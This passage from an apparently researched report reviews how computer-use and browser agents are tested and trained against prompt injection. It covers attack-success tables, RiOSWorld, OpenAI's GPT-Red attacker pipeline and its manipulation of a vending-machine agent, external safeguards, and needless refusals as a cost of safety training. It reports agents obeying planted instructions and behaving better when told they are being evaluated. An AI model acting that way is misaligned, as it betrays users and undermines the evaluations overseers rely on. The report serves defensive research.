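| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

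Attacks succeeded equally often against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, but for different reasons. 3.7 Sonnet followed the planted instruction in 32 of the 35 cases where it reached the text. Opus 4.6 always reached the text, but in half the cases it identified the attack in its reasoning and continued with the user's task. Opus 4.5 was capable enough to finish nearly every attack but seldom detected one. Greater skill therefore made attacks more dangerous until detection also improved.

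These were the 50 cases that had worked best against earlier agents, so the percentages overstate the risk of an average attack. They also don't cover models released after Opus 4.6.

### Risky pages and risky requests

*RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues) tests a wider range of conduct with 492 tasks on virtual machines. In 254 of them, the danger comes from the environment, such as a phishing site or a pop-up, and in the other 238 it comes from the user's request, such as a request to publish a project that contains a password. In some tasks, an outside program starts the threat while the agent is working.

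A model judge reads the agent's reasoning and actions to decide whether the agent intended to do something risky, and code checks whether the risky outcome happened. Averaged over ten models, the rates were 84.9 per cent for intention and 59.6 per cent for completion. On phishing sites, the rates were 99.2 per cent for intention and 83.7 per cent for completion.

The models, which include GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from before mid-2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. They also overstate how often those models would have caused harm in ordinary use, because Yang and colleagues mostly kept tasks that often triggered a risk and counted an attempt as unsafe if any step was risky.

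The paper also reports that 64.59 per cent of agents with a risky intention failed to carry it out. This doesn't fit its other results, because even if every agent without such an intention had caused harm by accident, the completion rate would be only about 45 per cent. The 64.59 per cent is probably the share that succeeded.

Measuring intention and completion separately is useful for training because unsafe actions can have different causes. Some agents tried to close a pop-up but missed the small "X" and clicked the advertisement. Penalizing that click would mainly teach them to aim better, whereas an agent that types a password into a fake login page needs to learn caution.

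### Training against an attacker that adapts

A fixed set of attacks stops being useful as the agent improves, because the agent learns nothing from a group of attempts in which it always resists the attack and finishes the task. Developers therefore train a second model to find attacks that still work.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the agent built into Atlas, its browser. In December 2025, OpenAI explained that it chose this method because a realistic attack may succeed or fail only after many steps. ITPro reports that OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent against the attacker, prioritizing attacks that the agent was failing to resist.

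Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a much larger version of this method at OpenAI:

1. The system takes an ordinary training task and picks a place where outsiders could add content, such as an email or a comment under an article.
2. The attacker model receives a goal, tries different attacks on the agent and submits one.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real outsider could not carry out.
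4. The system inserts the attack, and the agent continues its task.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works. The agent earns one for resisting it and completing the original task.

For computer use, the attacker alters a limited part of the screenshot, such as an advertising banner. Training the attacker took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

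OpenAI used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the trained model in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, under 4 per cent of attacks succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people had written for the competition, apart from one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success. On the hardest attacks and on types of task kept out of training, it resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of attacks.

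The competition's agents work through function calls, so these results don't show how well GPT-5.6 resists attacks while reading screenshots. The comparison with older models can't isolate the effect of this training either, because those models differ from GPT-5.6 in many other ways.

Hashmi and colleagues give a clearer breakdown for a small agent with 4 billion parameters. They trained it in a world model, a language model that predicts the next page after each action, so no one had to build the sites. The first stage consisted of ordinary tasks. The second added an attacker that earned a reward only if its text turned a successful attempt into a failure. The percentages below show how many tasks a model judge considered complete:

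| Agent | No attack | Attackers from training | Unfamiliar attacker, Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.9% | 48.1% | 23.0% |
| After ordinary tasks | 79.3% | 54.3% | – |
| After attack training | 81.3% | 57.5% | 30.7% |

Under the familiar attackers, 6.3 of the 9.4 points of improvement came in the first stage of training, before the agent had seen any attack. Getting better at the task apparently also made the agent harder to divert. But an agent that skipped this stage and went straight to attack training reached 57.0 per cent, so the two kinds of training seem to provide much of the same benefit.

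These results come from one trained agent, tested several times. The world model and the judge also make mistakes. In a real browser without attacks, the agent from the end of the first stage completed 44.4 per cent of the tasks by a strict check, up from 25.6 per cent before training. The researchers did not test the attack-trained agent in a real browser.

### Separating training from safeguards added later

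Safeguards outside a model can stop an attack that the model fails to resist. Anthropic lists five protections for Claude in Chrome, its browser agent. One of them, reinforcement learning, changes the model itself. The other four are outside the model: classifiers that scan incoming content, limits on what the agent can access, a list of blocked sites, and confirmation screens for certain high-risk actions.

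Attacks on Operator succeeded in 7.6 per cent of the 864 cases with its confirmation requests and injection warnings, but in 30.9 per cent when a simulated user approved everything. The lower figure assumes that the user reads every warning and stops the attack, but someone who has approved many harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 without the product's other safeguards, so the result of under 4 per cent reflects the model alone. Anthropic rewards Claude in training for recognizing and refusing instructions planted in simulated web pages, and reports a success rate of about 1 per cent for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in browser use. But it also says new safeguards substantially improved safety, so the 1 per cent can't be attributed to training.

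That figure is also hard to compare with the 83 per cent that Liao and colleagues found for the same model. They chose attacks that had already proved effective. Their agent also controlled a whole desktop and may not have had all the browser product's safeguards. Either figure alone would give a buyer a very misleading idea of the risk.

None of these results measures how often training makes an agent ask the user before paying. Microsoft checks whether the agent handles such moments correctly in the recordings used to train Fara-1.5, but a developer would also need to report how often the trained agent asks when it should and how often it asks when it doesn't need to.

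### Learning only the planted cases

An agent may learn to recognize the style of its training attacks without learning to distrust outsiders' instructions in general. Liao and colleagues found that Meta SecAlign, which was trained on a fixed set of injections, still followed malicious instructions in about half of the 50 high-risk cases. In Hashmi and colleagues' experiment, the second stage raised completion by 5.8 points against the earliest version of the attacker but by only 1.1 points against the latest.

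The best way to check whether an agent's resistance to attack generalizes is to test it with attackers that had no part in training. Hashmi and colleagues' agent gained 7.7 points against one such attacker, Kimi-K3, nearly as much as it gained against the attackers used in training, so what it learned did generalize. Even so, it completed fewer than a third of its tasks under Kimi-K3's attack. GPT-5.6 did much better against attacks written by people, though OpenAI had trained it with far more computing power.

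Even attacks that rarely succeed pose a considerable risk on the open web, where attackers can try repeatedly. If an agent meets 100 independent attacks, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### Behaving well only in a test

A model that recognizes a simulation may resist an attack that it would obey on a real site. The WARP experiment described earlier gives this concern some support, because attacks succeeded less often after the researchers told models that the task was an evaluation.

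Google tries to prevent this by making its simulated web realistic. Developers could also test the same attack on a realistic site and an obviously artificial one, before and after safety training, to see whether training increases the difference in the agent's behavior between the two sites.

A weakness found in a simulation can also exist in the real system. GPT-Red practised attacking a simulated version of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. But an agent that resists every simulated attack may still fail elsewhere, so failures in a simulation are easier to interpret than successes.

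### The cost in usefulness

Safety training could also make an agent refuse too often or ask permission for every click. The published results don't show a large loss in ordinary task completion. *CorrGRPO* reports that its method improved completion for all three models tested. In Hashmi and colleagues' experiment, completion without attacks fell by 2 points after the first round of attack training but ended 2 points above its level at the start of that stage. Two points is only three of the 150 tasks, so the result is better evidence against a large loss than for a gain.

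Such averages can miss the errors that safety training is most likely to cause. An agent could complete every ordinary form and still refuse a host's reasonable request for an arrival time. Developers would need to test agents on harmless pages that resemble attacks and report needless refusals separately from successful attacks. They would also need to count how often an agent asks for confirmation. A single question before paying for the Lisbon flat gives the user a real choice without making them approve all fourteen actions, which would save them little work.
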